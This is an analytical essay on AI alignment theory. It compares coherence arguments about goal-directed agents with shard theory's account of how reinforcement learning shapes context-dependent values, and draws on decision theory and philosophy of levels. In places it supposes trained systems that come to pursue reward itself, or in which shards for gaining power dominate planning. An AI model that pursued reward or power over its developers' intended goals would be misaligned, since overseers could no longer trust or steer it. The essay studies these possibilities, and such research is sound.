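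Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for classes he can't attend and fewer hours than he had for $5. If the program only wants its user to have money and a membership, preferably a good one, but weighs these aims inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. The same choices could be coherent if the program wanted exactly this outcome or valued the negotiation itself.

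This raises the question of what preferences are, if they aren't just patterns in behaviour. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy where they are. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. The example makes it plausible that internal conflict is real and affects later behaviour, but it is less useful for finding preferences in a machine. In a footnote, Grace says it isn't clear when an internal feature counts as a preference, and suggests that this depends on something like whether it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But that is also a fact about behaviour, so Shah's construction may still apply until someone can identify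 a system's preferences in another way.

Grace then needs a premise about what makes an incoherent creature change, and she relies on the creature reforming itself and on design or selection from outside. AI Impacts gives four rough conditions for self-reform. The creature must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be big enough to be worth its attention, it must see the loss as a reason to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. A thermostat meets none of these conditions, but the woman met the first three after her bad months. She didn't obviously meet the fourth, since she still thinks only about dogs at the kennels, but using the spreadsheet corrected her spending anyway.

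An argument from selection assumes less about the creature. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators with random sets of reflexes, where each reflex turns one kind of local situation into another. Most of these sets are incoherent, and some replicators turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. The cycle is wasteful by the standard of the replicator's rate of reproduction, just as the thermostat's behaviour is wasteful by the standard of the householder's electricity bill.

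The remaining premises are about where reform leads, and Grace offers them as plausible hypotheses:

- Reformed creatures end up much as they were, only less conflicted. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. It will more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop a passion for riding dolphins.
- Coherent strategies waste less, so they push the world harder in one direction. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat will get less far in any direction than either would alone.
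- Reform rarely produces a creature that cares only about carrying out a particular sequence of twitches. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about things like money, points or clicks, and would end up pursuing those more shrewdly.

The first and third hypotheses assume that the creature starts with fairly ordinary aims. That is reasonable for systems that people build for profit, but it follows from facts about people and markets, not from a coherence theorem. Shah could accept all three hypotheses and still be right that the theorems alone don't imply goal-directed behaviour. Grace accepts that he may have meant only this. She concludes only that coherence exerts some force towards goal-directed behaviour, and so at least weakly towards risk. She doesn't know how strong the force is, and notes that people still give incoherent answers to the Allais paradox.

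If coherence means non-domination, the coherence picture forbids some behaviour. It would conflict with shard theory if that theory held that trained systems keep wasting resources however capable they become. Udell and Turner don't claim that, and both expect some bargain or common measure to reduce the waste. But P4 requires more than an absence of conflict. For example, the woman's accountant and her sister can both expect her to waste nothing in the new city and still disagree about whether she will spend her fortune on dogs.

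### Ngo's doubts about behaviour in the real world

Strong coherence avoids Shah's construction by defining the utility function over states, so the order of the robot's twitches can't affect its utility. The robot doesn't steer towards any particular state, and the obvious function over states that fits it values all states equally. That function also fits every other policy, so the definition has to exclude it. The thermostat meets the definition, so a system can be strongly coherent without being capable. The chess program meets it too if the only states are positions on the board. If the states include the rest of the computer, the program may look less like a maximiser, because it does nothing to obtain extra memory that might help it win.

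In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo examines what it would take to apply coherence to real agents. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical choices at a single time. Yudkowsky's prediction that highly optimised agents will look coherent concerns observed behaviour over a period, so it needs a definition that the axioms don't provide. Ngo tries two. If outcomes are whole histories of the universe, Shah's construction applies and no observed choices are ever incoherent. If outcomes are states, each state has a value that obeys a Bellman equation:

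V(s) = u(s) + the expected V of the next state, if the agent takes its best action in s.

Here u(s) is the fixed value of being in state s. Ngo's test case is a version of Omohundro's circular traveller, who starts in San Francisco and pays $50 for each of the three legs of a trip back there. If he could have stayed where he was each time, his payments imply that being in San Francisco is worth at least $150 more to him than being in San Francisco. No assignment of values to the three cities allows that, so he is incoherent under the definition.

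Ngo then raises three problems for this definition. One is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He doesn't press this objection for very intelligent systems, because the better an agent is at achieving high utility, the more it would lose if its utility function changed.

Ngo considers it more important that a function over states leaves out many natural goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. No single state shows whether she has succeeded, since records of earlier years may be missing or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo thinks almost everyone cares to some extent about keeping rules or being virtuous, and that these are also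 preferences about histories. Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as services with limits on the time and resources they use also involves preferences about histories.

The last problem is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. By the time the traveller is back in San Francisco, he is older and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking his choices were never inconsistent. Most people would call it incoherent to refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, because they don't count the memory of the first offer as a relevant difference. But no theorem requires an agent to ignore that memory, or rules out an agent that cares enormously about a detail like the rustling of leaves.

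Ngo concludes that the prediction has content only if outcomes are sorted by the features people consider important, and that the standard arguments no longer apply once they are. He would stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and speak instead of goal-directedness, which is explicitly a matter of judgement. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument.

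### Restrictions on outcomes, simplicity and time

Ngo shows that the mathematics doesn't supply the restrictions, but they could still come from facts about the agent or whatever produces it. For example, two outcomes could count as different only if the difference would matter to the people, or affect the processes, that build, train or select a system. If nobody cares which way the robot twitches, its eight possible runs count as one outcome, and no utility function over outcomes can favour LRR. If the robot can also keep still, and each twitch uses charge its owner would rather save, then keeping still is better than any of the eight runs. Coherence now restricts what the robot should do, but only because of an assumption about what its owner wants.

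Philosophers face a similar choice when they defend expected utility theory by redescribing outcomes. Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, starts from two assumptions that would limit such redescription. One is that considerations irrelevant to an agent's values shouldn't determine her choices. This rules out choices that depend on the rustling leaves, provided that she doesn't value them. The other is that consequentialist reasoning concerns only the future. This rules out the traveller's appeal to the journey behind him, but it also seems to rule out the musician's concern for whether he really played the first half of the song.

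Simplicity is another kind of restriction. The table for the twitching robot has seven entries, and a table for thirty steps would have more than a billion. A utility function that just copies the table predicts nothing that isn't already in it. The accountant's function uses a single exchange rate, four months of dog care to one diamond, to account for dozens of purchases and predict new ones. But simplicity isn't enough by itself, because a function has predictive value only if it is simpler than the behaviour it accounts for. A robot that always twitches left maximises the number of left twitches, a function that is very simple but no more informative than the policy.

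Whether a real system counts as strongly coherent can depend on how simple its utility function must be. A commenter under *Contra “Strong Coherence”* gives the example of large models trained to predict data. The commenter wouldn't expect these models to be strongly coherent if that requires a simple, narrowly focused utility function, because their training objective is extremely broad. Without that requirement, they may count as strongly coherent, since what a model does in one context doesn't interfere with what it does in another.

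For shard theory, the restriction on time matters most. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day, and agrees that it faces no obvious pressure from within to change. A dealer could sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones each Tuesday and buy the ball back for ten each Wednesday, and the creature would consider every trade fair. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the creature then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better, so the pressure to value red balls the same every day would come from her.

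The woman's fondness for dogs may depend on where she is, just as the creature's valuations depend on the day. If a month's care for a dog she has just seen and a month's care for a dog far away count as different goods, one utility function can cover both, which is consistent with shard theory. Strong coherence, read strictly enough to be informative, doesn't allow that. It requires dog care to have the same value wherever she is, so the move should change her opportunities but not her priorities. Shard theory gives a reason to favour her sister's forecast instead, and a year of bank statements could show which forecast was better. On this strict notion of coherence, P4 is false. A defender could reply that strong coherence holds only in the capability limit, but that limit excludes only missed gains, and it is hard to say what gain she misses by caring about dogs only when she sees them.

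## What shard theory says happens inside a trained network

Shard theory's account of learning gives a reason to agree with the sister, who expects the woman to stop spending on dogs once there are no kennels nearby. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward only strengthens computations in a brain or an artificial network, rather than installing a goal there. The strengthened computations stay tied to the circumstances in which they ran. Pope and Turner were writing mostly about people, but they expect something similar in AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

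### From a lollipop to a plan

Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, starts with the example of a newborn baby. His reward circuits are inborn, but his neocortex, which will later make most of his decisions, begins with random connections. So apart from some reflexes, he moves at random. Eventually he gets a lollipop onto his tongue, and the sugar activates the reward circuits.

These circuits can detect sweetness but not lollipops, so they need a crude rule for what to strengthen. Udell suggests that they strengthen every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds, except those already running before then. One of the strengthened computations made the baby reach for a bright red disc in the middle of his visual field. That computation is now more likely to run when he sees a red disc, and it gets stronger still if it brings him another lollipop. The rule also strengthens random twitches from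 those 30 seconds, but twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so at most they survive as tics.

Computations can then form chains. If the baby happens to scream and this brings a red disc close enough to see, he reaches for it and tastes sugar, and the reward strengthens both the screaming and the reaching. Udell calls the simple computations subshards. A typical shard is a chain of many subshards and responds to a wider range of situations than any one of them.

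Meanwhile the brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, which gives it a model of the world. Turner and Pope give the example of a baby who likes juice. His model of the room includes a pouch of juice that is within reach but out of sight. When he happens to turn round, he sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens turning round when he models juice as being behind him, so his behaviour now depends on where he thinks the juice is, even when he can't see it. Udell adds that shards share a world model only to the extent that they share the circuits that detect features of the world. A shard with its own detectors would categorise the world in its own way, and its categories would affect behaviour only while the shard was active.

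Once the baby can predict the results of his movements, reward can also strengthen pieces of computation such as "if this movement would bring juice into view, make it", which give him a crude planner. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so reward tends to eliminate such dithering. Turner and Pope call the process that settles on a plan "bidding". When the juice shard is active, it affects the planner in ways that made juice-drinking plans more likely in the past, for example by bringing a memory of juice to mind. Shards need not be as cunning as the word "bidding" suggests, because a shard would use a tactic that has never led to reward only by chance.

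In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that a person's values influence both which plans occur to them and how they rank those plans. People thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building will first imagine firefighters rescuing her. They are unlikely even to consider a plan in which the building explodes and her body flies out.

In one of Udell's examples of negotiation between large shards, a student turns down a place at a top law school, despite the money, because she dislikes her egotistical streak and thinks life at a big firm would feed it. In shard theory's terms, the career would repeatedly reward her egotistical shard, but her other shards can still block the plan. Udell says her choice would be mysterious if she had one fixed utility function and treated a career only as a means to an end. But a utility function could rank becoming an egotist low,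 so her refusal doesn't by itself favour shards over a utility function.

### The same steps in a machine

Turner applies the account to a machine in a proposal for training an AI that makes diamonds. He begins with a network that has learned to perceive, predict and act by imitating people. Its developers then give it a series of tasks, such as walking to a diamond, winning simulated chess games and solving increasingly hard mazes. Each time it completes a task, it ends up near a diamond and receives reward. Training might first produce a simple rule, "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", which could grow into a shard that influences plans about diamonds.

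A toy version shows how a single reward can create an influence that depends on context. Let x be 1 if the robot sees a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The network gives "approach" the score w₁x and "leave" the score w₂x, and approaches with probability

p = exp(w₁x) / (exp(w₁x) + exp(w₂x)).

Both weights start at 0, so the robot approaches half the time whatever it sees. After each action, a basic training method called REINFORCE changes each weight w by

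Δw = α × R × (the slope, with respect to w, of the log probability of the action taken),

where R is the reward and α sets the size of the step. Suppose the robot sees a diamond and approaches it, with R = 1 and α = 1. Then w₁ rises by 0.5 and w₂ falls by 0.5. The next time the robot sees a diamond, it will approach with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. When it sees no diamond, x is 0 and the probability is still 50 per cent.

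The reward affects the robot only by scaling the change in its weights. The robot could keep approaching diamonds indefinitely without representing reward, which is why shard theorists compare reward to a chisel. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) relates this to the distinction between direct and amortised methods. A direct method searches for the best action each time, while an amortised one runs a policy that has stored what worked before. REINFORCE is an amortised method, so on this reading shards are cached behaviours.

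The same essay raises the question of why behaviour should split into separate shards at all. The toy robot example suggests part of an answer, because the reward changed only the weights in use when the robot acted. But in a large network the same weights serve many purposes, so a change made in one context can affect others. We therefore have to examine trained networks to find out whether training produces fairly separate parts. Turner has since reported evidence of several situational shards in a maze-solving network.

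### What counts as a shard

A shard is learned and depends on context, which distinguishes it from three more familiar things, though not always sharply.

Shards are learned, unlike inborn reflexes such as blinking. The simplest shards still resemble reflexes. For example, reaching for a red disc is a fixed response to seeing it. Turner and Pope estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. More developed shards respond to concepts in the world model, such as juice behind one's back.

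In many theories that divide the mind into subagents, each subagent has a goal and plans how to reach it. By default, a shard does no planning and only influences a planner it shares with other shards. But one researcher who uses a subagent model has replied that his subagents can also be inactive most of the time, and that some of them only repeat habits. The large shards in the negotiations Udell describes are also hard to distinguish from subagents.

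Udell's description of shards as terms in a utility function is an approximation. A term applies in every situation, so if the woman with the dogs and the diamonds maximised 10 × (months of dog care) + 40 × (diamonds), dog care would count in full even at the jeweller's. A dog shard would have no effect there unless something brought dogs to mind. At the kennels, its strength would depend on her history of reward, which needn't match the value she would put on dog care if she thought about it.

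Pope's view makes the boundaries between shards even harder to draw. He considers a three-layer network trained with REINFORCE. One can describe it as a single agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training is identical either way. The choice of description becomes informative only if the layers specialise. Suppose the developer rewards manipulating people, solving maths problems and helping people, each layer can handle just one of these tasks, and each reward changes only the layer responsible for it. The layer that helps people would then never come to value manipulating them, and the network's behaviour would be a compromise among parts with different values. Real specialisation is much messier, so Pope thinks of a continuous range of possible internal agents, with shards as the dense regions in it.

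### The missing definition

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher outside the shard theory group, reviewed the programme in December 2022. He found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding shards in a given agent. As far as he could tell, the theory also didn't specify what form bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* similarly argues that the theory doesn't yet make enough concrete, formal predictions to count as a theory of how values form in artificial learners.

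A description of how the lamprey, a parasitic fish, decides what to do shows what a complete specification could look like. One reader of Turner and Pope's account compared the two. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain each handle one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest, and send a signal whose strength reflects how valuable that behaviour seems at the moment. Another structure keeps every behaviour switched off except the one with the strongest signal. A researcher could test that rule, but shard theory has no equivalent, and "the shards negotiated" can describe almost any outcome.

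A related worry is that the word "shard" adds nothing. Another reader pointed out that much of the theory matches a familiar design for game-playing programs, in which one part of a network predicts, another acts and a third estimates value. Neural networks often learn responses that depend on context, so calling the third part a set of shards may not help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing it is a neural network.

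Defenders reply that the theory does rule things out, because a shard must have a history of reinforcement in similar contexts. This is fair when the training history is known. If a network trained only to approach diamonds in mazes showed a strong, stable attraction to rubies, anyone who explained it with a ruby shard would have to say which rewards had built that shard. The reply is less useful for very large networks, where almost any behaviour has some plausible precursor in training.

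Turner has said that he got stuck and burned out before his written account went past an introductory level, and that he turned to experiments instead. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have supplied the missing definition of a shard. Researchers can find circuits that influence decisions in particular contexts, but they must still use their judgement to decide whether a given circuit is one shard, several or part of one.

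### Nine theses, core and optional

Chan's review also separates shard theory into nine theses, which makes it easier to accept some parts and reject others. The table paraphrases them and lists the main topic of each.

| Thesis | Mainly a claim about | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shards, active in particular contexts, make up an agent | Internals | Core |
| 2. Most shards respond to concepts in the world model, not to raw sensations or reward | Internals | Core |
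| 3. Active shards influence a planner in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Internals | Core |
| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent pursues | Behaviour | Separable |
| 5. Shards that pursue a goal strategically in all contexts come to control the agent's actions | Behaviour | Optional |
| 6. Final values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on the network's design | Training | Optional |
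| 7. Developers can reliably shape final values by choosing when to give reward | Training | Optional |
| 8. Developers needn't treat it as a separate problem that an agent learns a goal other than the rewarded one | Training | Optional |
| 9. The theory describes how human values form | Training, in people | Optional |

Chan calls the first thesis the primary claim. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* separates the claims that use the concept of a shard from those that don't. By that test, theses 4, 6, 7 and 8 could all be true of a network without shards. Someone could also accept the first three theses and reject the last five.

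Thesis 4 can be separated from the others, but it has attracted the most argument. Pope says on AXRP that the language model GPT-4 was trained to minimise its prediction errors, but that doing so isn't its goal. Chan agrees that reward isn't always what an agent pursues, but thinks that training on more kinds of task leaves fewer features that coincide perfectly with reward, and so favours agents that aim at reward itself. One defender of the thesis replied with an imaginary glitch in the game StarCraft that gives a million points for 300 precise actions in a row. An agent that never stumbles on the sequence never receives the reward, so training can't strengthen whatever would have earned it. The defender gave a 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents end up deciding mainly by something very close to reward, but about a 60 per cent chance that reward matters to them at least somewhat. The two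 sides therefore disagree less than the slogan "reward is not the optimization target" suggests.

For thesis 5, Chan gives a simple mechanism. Suppose each shard has a score, and the agent follows a shard with a probability that depends on its score, as the robot's choice did. A strategic "be healthy" shard and a candy shard both start at 0, so the agent follows each half the time. If the agent avoids sweet shops, the candy shard gets no more reward and stays at 0. Once the health shard's score reaches 3, the agent follows the candy shard only about 5 per cent of the time. Chan expects some such shift towards strategic shards if the theory is right, but he isn't sure whether it would look like a takeover or a merger.

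His evidence against theses 6 and 7 comes from small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face by combining waves of different frequencies. Transformers, the design behind current language models, used 3 to 5 main frequencies when they had a single layer, while a simpler kind of network of comparable size used up to 50, so the design mattered a good deal. Transformers trained on the same data with the same settings also ended up using different frequencies, apparently because they started from different random weights. If developers can't predict which frequencies a network will use for addition, they may also find it hard to predict a network's values. But frequencies aren't values, and the training involved no reward, so this evidence is a reason to be cautious about the theses but doesn't refute them.

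Thesis 9 conflicts with the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's argument that many human values are too heritable for people to have learned them from a nearly blank start. Shard theory's defenders answer that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome probably contains no mathematics. Genes could affect how fast a brain region learns, or how its neurons first connect, without specifying what it learns. This reconciles heritable values with learned ones but doesn't show that the theory is right about people. Chan points out that the theory could also be wrong about people and still describe artificial networks, which start with much less built in.

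### Influence from the top down

So far the account has been bottom-up, with rewards building simple responses that then combine into complex ones. But people also learn from the top down. Someone who decides to become a doctor will treat a failed exam as a reason to study differently, regardless of earlier rewards such as sugar or praise. *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research on how the brain learns values and raises this difficulty. In a reply to comments, its author accepts that shard theory is correct about very basic reinforcement learners, but wonders whether such systems might naturally develop higher-level goals that then influence the rest of the system.

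A commenter there argues that current systems have no process that would make them aim at reward, but that more advanced systems with a good internal predictor of reward, like the one people have, would probably work out what reward is and begin to pursue it. The commenter therefore accepts the shard account for simple networks but denies that it extends to capable ones.

Shard theory allows a person's present values to influence her later learning. When the law student refuses, for example, her values determine which rewards she will receive later. But Udell admits that the theory has no good explanation of why people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new punishment. The inborn reward circuits have no access to that improved understanding. Udell guesses that shards learn to control which thoughts and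 memories the brain goes on learning from, and so strengthen themselves or weaken competing shards. Until someone works this out in detail, the theory is more convincing for simple cases, such as the baby with a lollipop, than for an adult who decides to change.

The account of planning has a similar gap. One critic complained that the theory starts with simple rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate, but doesn't explain much of what happens in between. The old puzzle of how a collection of heuristics becomes a rational agent then applies to the shards themselves. Turner pointed to the story of the baby and the juice, which explains some of those steps, and agreed that a substantial gap remained.

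### Soares on the diamond maximiser

The diamond maximiser is a problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI. The task is to explain how to build an AI that definitely makes as much diamond as possible, even assuming unrealistic amounts of computing power. The purpose is to learn how to aim an AI at a chosen target at all. Turner's training proposal aims only for an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He thinks the institute chose the wrong problem, because a pure maximiser of one quantity would be very unnatural for training to produce.

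Nate Soares, a researcher at the institute, used the proposal to explain his doubts about shard theory in general. He grants that the network would have shards ("OK, sure, it has shards"), but doubts the theory's account of which shards it would have and what would happen to them. He argues that training that is only about diamonds produces an unintelligent robot, and that tasks hard enough to make it think will also reward other things, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond-related shards, he argues, may concern glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds.

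Turner answered that his series of tasks already included hard ones. He agreed that other shards would form and that the diamond shard might not form properly. He considers the second problem one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail, though he expects fairly simple measures to prevent it.

They disagree more about what happens once the system can examine its own shards and settle conflicts between them. Soares observes that most people probably couldn't bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand people one after another, but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant people, or might decide nearness had been distorting their judgement. The strength of a feeling doesn't determine whether a person keeps it. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, but on reflection keep the unease and drop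 the enjoyment.

Turner replies that a system which decides mainly by how many diamonds a plan will produce won't adopt a utility function that produces none. If other shards are strong too, he expects them to divide resources, for example by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. The argument is sound if the diamond shard is in charge when reflection begins, but Soares questions that assumption in his other objections. One participant in the discussion suspects that the shards closest to the planning machinery, perhaps for doing science or gaining power, would have far more influence. The system would then plan around an urge to eat ice cream on sight, and it might end up treating a diamond shard from the mazes the same way.

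Another participant suggests treating reflection as one more context. Developers could have the system reflect during training and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This follows naturally from shard theory, but the theory can't yet predict how strongly a shard that formed in mazes will be active when the system is thinking about itself.

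## Levels of description and what behaviour reveals about internals

Explanations at the same level tend to exclude each other, while explanations at different levels need not. *Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, 2024) illustrates this with a bushfire started by either a lightning strike or a discarded match. Evidence for the match counts against the lightning, but evidence that climate change has made such fires more likely doesn't count against either. The compatibility claim treats coherence arguments and shard theory as explanations at different levels, like climate change and the lightning. But descriptions at different levels can also conflict, depending on how much one level determines about the other.

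### Three accounts of levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying a system that processes information. The top level covers what the system computes and why. The middle level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to get from one to the other. The bottom level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

A program that puts a library's list of 1,000 surnames into alphabetical order can be described at three levels. At the top level, it returns the same names in order, so that readers can find them. At the middle level, it might use insertion sort, which takes each name in turn and compares it with the names already sorted, from the last one backwards, until it finds the right place, or merge sort, which keeps splitting the list in half and then merges the pieces in order. At the bottom level, it runs on the chips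 of a particular laptop.

An observer can't tell from the finished lists which method the program uses, but can tell by timing it. If the names arrive in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 9,000. If they arrive already sorted, insertion sort makes only 999 and merge sort about 5,000. Merge sort also usually needs room for a second copy of the list, so on a device with very little memory it might return nothing. The choice of method therefore affects some observations but not others, and under tight limits it can even change the output.

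The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We take the physical stance when we work from the system's material and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as its maker intended. We take the intentional stance when we credit it with the beliefs and goals it ought to have in its position, and predict that it will act rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess program usually takes the intentional stance. She assumes that it is trying to win and has noticed the attack on its queen, so she expects it to move the queen. If the program has a bug in its handling of castling, she may have to switch to the design stance to predict its mistakes. The accountant takes the intentional stance towards the woman with the dogs and the diamonds when he credits her with a utility function.

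Christian List, another philosopher, has a more general account, which doesn't mention purposes or minds. Each level has a set of possible ways for things to be, and a map assigns exactly one higher-level possibility to every lower-level one. For example, everything that happens to the woman in March, down to her nerve cells, determines her bank statement for March. Many different Marches would have produced the same statement, so the statement doesn't determine what happened in her head. Robertson and Wilson point out that if a level requires only such a map, levels are easy to create. Rounding every figure to the nearest pound would create a new one without explaining anything. List uses such levels as part of a fuller theory, and some contributors to the same volume would rather stop talking about levels. Robertson and Wilson's objection is fair as a point about explanation, but the map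 is enough to determine when two descriptions can both be true.

### When two descriptions are compatible

A lower-level description allows some mechanisms and excludes others. A higher-level description allows some behaviour in each situation and excludes the rest. The two are compatible if they cover the same situations and at least one of the allowed mechanisms produces allowed behaviour in all of them. In symbols, let M be the set of allowed mechanisms, S the set of situations, b(m, s) what mechanism m does in situation s, and H(s) the behaviour that the higher-level description allows there. Then the descriptions are compatible exactly when

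there is some m in M such that b(m, s) is in H(s) for every s in S.

To test whether the two pictures are compatible, both descriptions have to cover the same situations. If shard theory applied only to situations like those in training, and the coherence picture only to new ones, the two would never contradict each other, but we wouldn't learn whether one system could fit both. A single mechanism also has to explain the behaviour in all of these situations. Suppose the woman's sister explains the woman's spending near the kennels by a fondness for dogs she can see, and would explain any continued spending in the new city by a fondness for dogs in general. The sister hasn't yet reconciled her picture with the accountant's, because she has given the woman a different motive in each place.

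P4, the claim that nothing observable separates the two pictures, was supposed to follow from P1 (coherence arguments constrain only behaviour) and P3 (shard theory describes only internals). A parallel case shows that this inference fails. A salesman promises that a program will sort any list of a million names within a second, and an engineer reports that it uses insertion sort. The promise concerns only behaviour, and the report concerns only internals. But insertion sort needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million names in reverse order, which takes more than eight minutes at a billion comparisons per second. If the engineer is right, the promise is false, and timing the program on such a list would show it.

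P4 doesn't account for two facts. First, people can inspect internals, as researchers have done with small game-playing networks. Their findings may support shard theory or count against it without affecting the coherence arguments, which is enough to distinguish the two pictures. A defender of P4 could reply that it claims only that the pictures can't conflict. But even this weaker claim doesn't account for the second fact, which is that internals limit behaviour. If the woman's fondness for dogs is active only when she sees them, and nothing else in her head favours dogs, she won't pay for their care from another city.

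This doesn't show that the two pictures conflict, since a spreadsheet habit that is active everywhere might satisfy both. To establish that they are compatible, a defender also needs the premise that some mechanism shard theory allows produces the policy the coherence picture requires. Whether one does depends on how separate influences combine into one choice, which P1 and P3 don't address. Even with that premise, P4 needs more support, because a system that could have had a mechanism fitting both pictures may in fact have one that fits only shard theory.

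### Utility as a summary of choices or a state of mind

P1 also leaves open what a utility function is. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe two answers. Behaviourists hold that preferences and utilities only redescribe patterns of choice, while mentalists hold that they are features of the agent as real as electrons, although nobody observes them directly.

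Dietrich and List defend mentalism, mainly against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for what they called "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. P4 comes close to this view when behaviour is the only evidence.

Dietrich and List argue that behaviourism in economics confuses the evidence for a theory with the theory's content. Archaeologists have pots and broken tools as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. The evidence available to a science can also grow, as it did when physicists detected the Higgs boson. Economists could use verbal reports or brain scans.

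An example from Amartya Sen shows how different motives can lead to the same choices. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, she takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices, because she first chose the medium apple over the small one and then the small over the medium. She is being polite, so calling her irrational would be a poor explanation. But she might have complicated preferences about apples in particular company, follow a rule against taking the largest, or want her hosts to think well of her. All three explanations fit her choices, but they could predict different behaviour in other situations. If she only wants to look polite, she may take the large apple when she thinks nobody will notice, whereas someone who has made the rule her own would leave it.

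Dietrich and List also argue for mentalism directly. The best current theories of decision-making refer to something that plays the role of preferences and something that plays the role of beliefs. Scientists in other fields provisionally accept whatever their best theories refer to, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories, so economists should do the same. This is a reasonable argument about people, whose choices such theories have long helped to explain. It gives less support to the idea that a trained network has a real utility function, because no comparably well-tested theory of networks refers to one. Dietrich and List also don't claim that a real preference must correspond to a particular brain process. They think preferences belong to a higher level, so failing to find a "utility circuit" in a network wouldn't by itself show that the network has no utility function.

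Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, takes the behaviourist side without denying that people have minds. Ordinary explanations refer to fairly general desires, such as a desire to drink some coffee. The preferences in a decision-theoretic model concern much more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to each of these outcomes, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. She would therefore treat the model's preferences as a summary of choices, from which one can infer the more general desires that explain those choices. On this reading, decision theory also applies to rats, pigeons and any other consistent chooser, whatever its psychology.

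This fits the woman's case well. One utility function can cover all her choices if it assigns separate values to caring for a dog she has just seen and caring for a distant one. On Thoma's reading, though, an observer needn't suppose that she has two precise valuations in her head. She might just have a fondness for dogs that seeing them brings out, as her sister thinks. The observer would have learned about that fondness only by noticing how her choices vary with her surroundings, so a summary that left out the surroundings would not help to identify it.

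Even a complete set of preferences may not determine what someone believes. Suppose a man is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if it doesn't. He may think rain and dry weather are equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or he may think dry weather is three times as likely, but value the money three times as much if it rains, perhaps because he'd need a taxi. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines cases like this, in which two representations determine the same preferences but aren't psychologically equivalent.

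In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that the mentalistic reading of decision theory is better for describing how agents choose, but that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable for saying how they should choose. If he is right, it is difficult to use money pumps to forecast what an AI will do, because money pumps are usually arguments about how an agent should choose. Someone who uses them this way may start with a utility function that only summarises choices and end with one that is supposed to explain them.

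### Which reading each coherence argument needs

Some versions of the coherence argument need only the behaviourist reading, and others need something inside the agent.

| Argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Any preference relation that meets the axioms, including one that only summarises choices |
| The argument criticised in *There are no coherence theorems* | A summary of choices, since it concludes only that advanced agents will be "representable as" maximisers |
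| Yudkowsky's argument about Robert, the hospital administrator | A real aim of saving lives, but only a summary for the price of a life |
| Omohundro's argument about self-improving systems | A real utility function inside the system |
| Grace's argument for a force towards coherence | Real preferences, by which the creature's behaviour counts as wasteful |
| Selection by developers or competitors | Real losses to whoever is selecting, but only a summary for the system |

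Omohundro's argument has the largest gap, because the theorem doesn't require a system to store a utility function. A self-improving system might well store one for engineering convenience.

The reading also affects what the argument assumes at the start. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as advice for someone who already has probabilistic beliefs and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes. Grace's version likewise starts from things the agent already cares about. In the discussion of her essay, Shah agreed that the argument works if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably fairly simple, but he thought that this already assumes goal-directedness.

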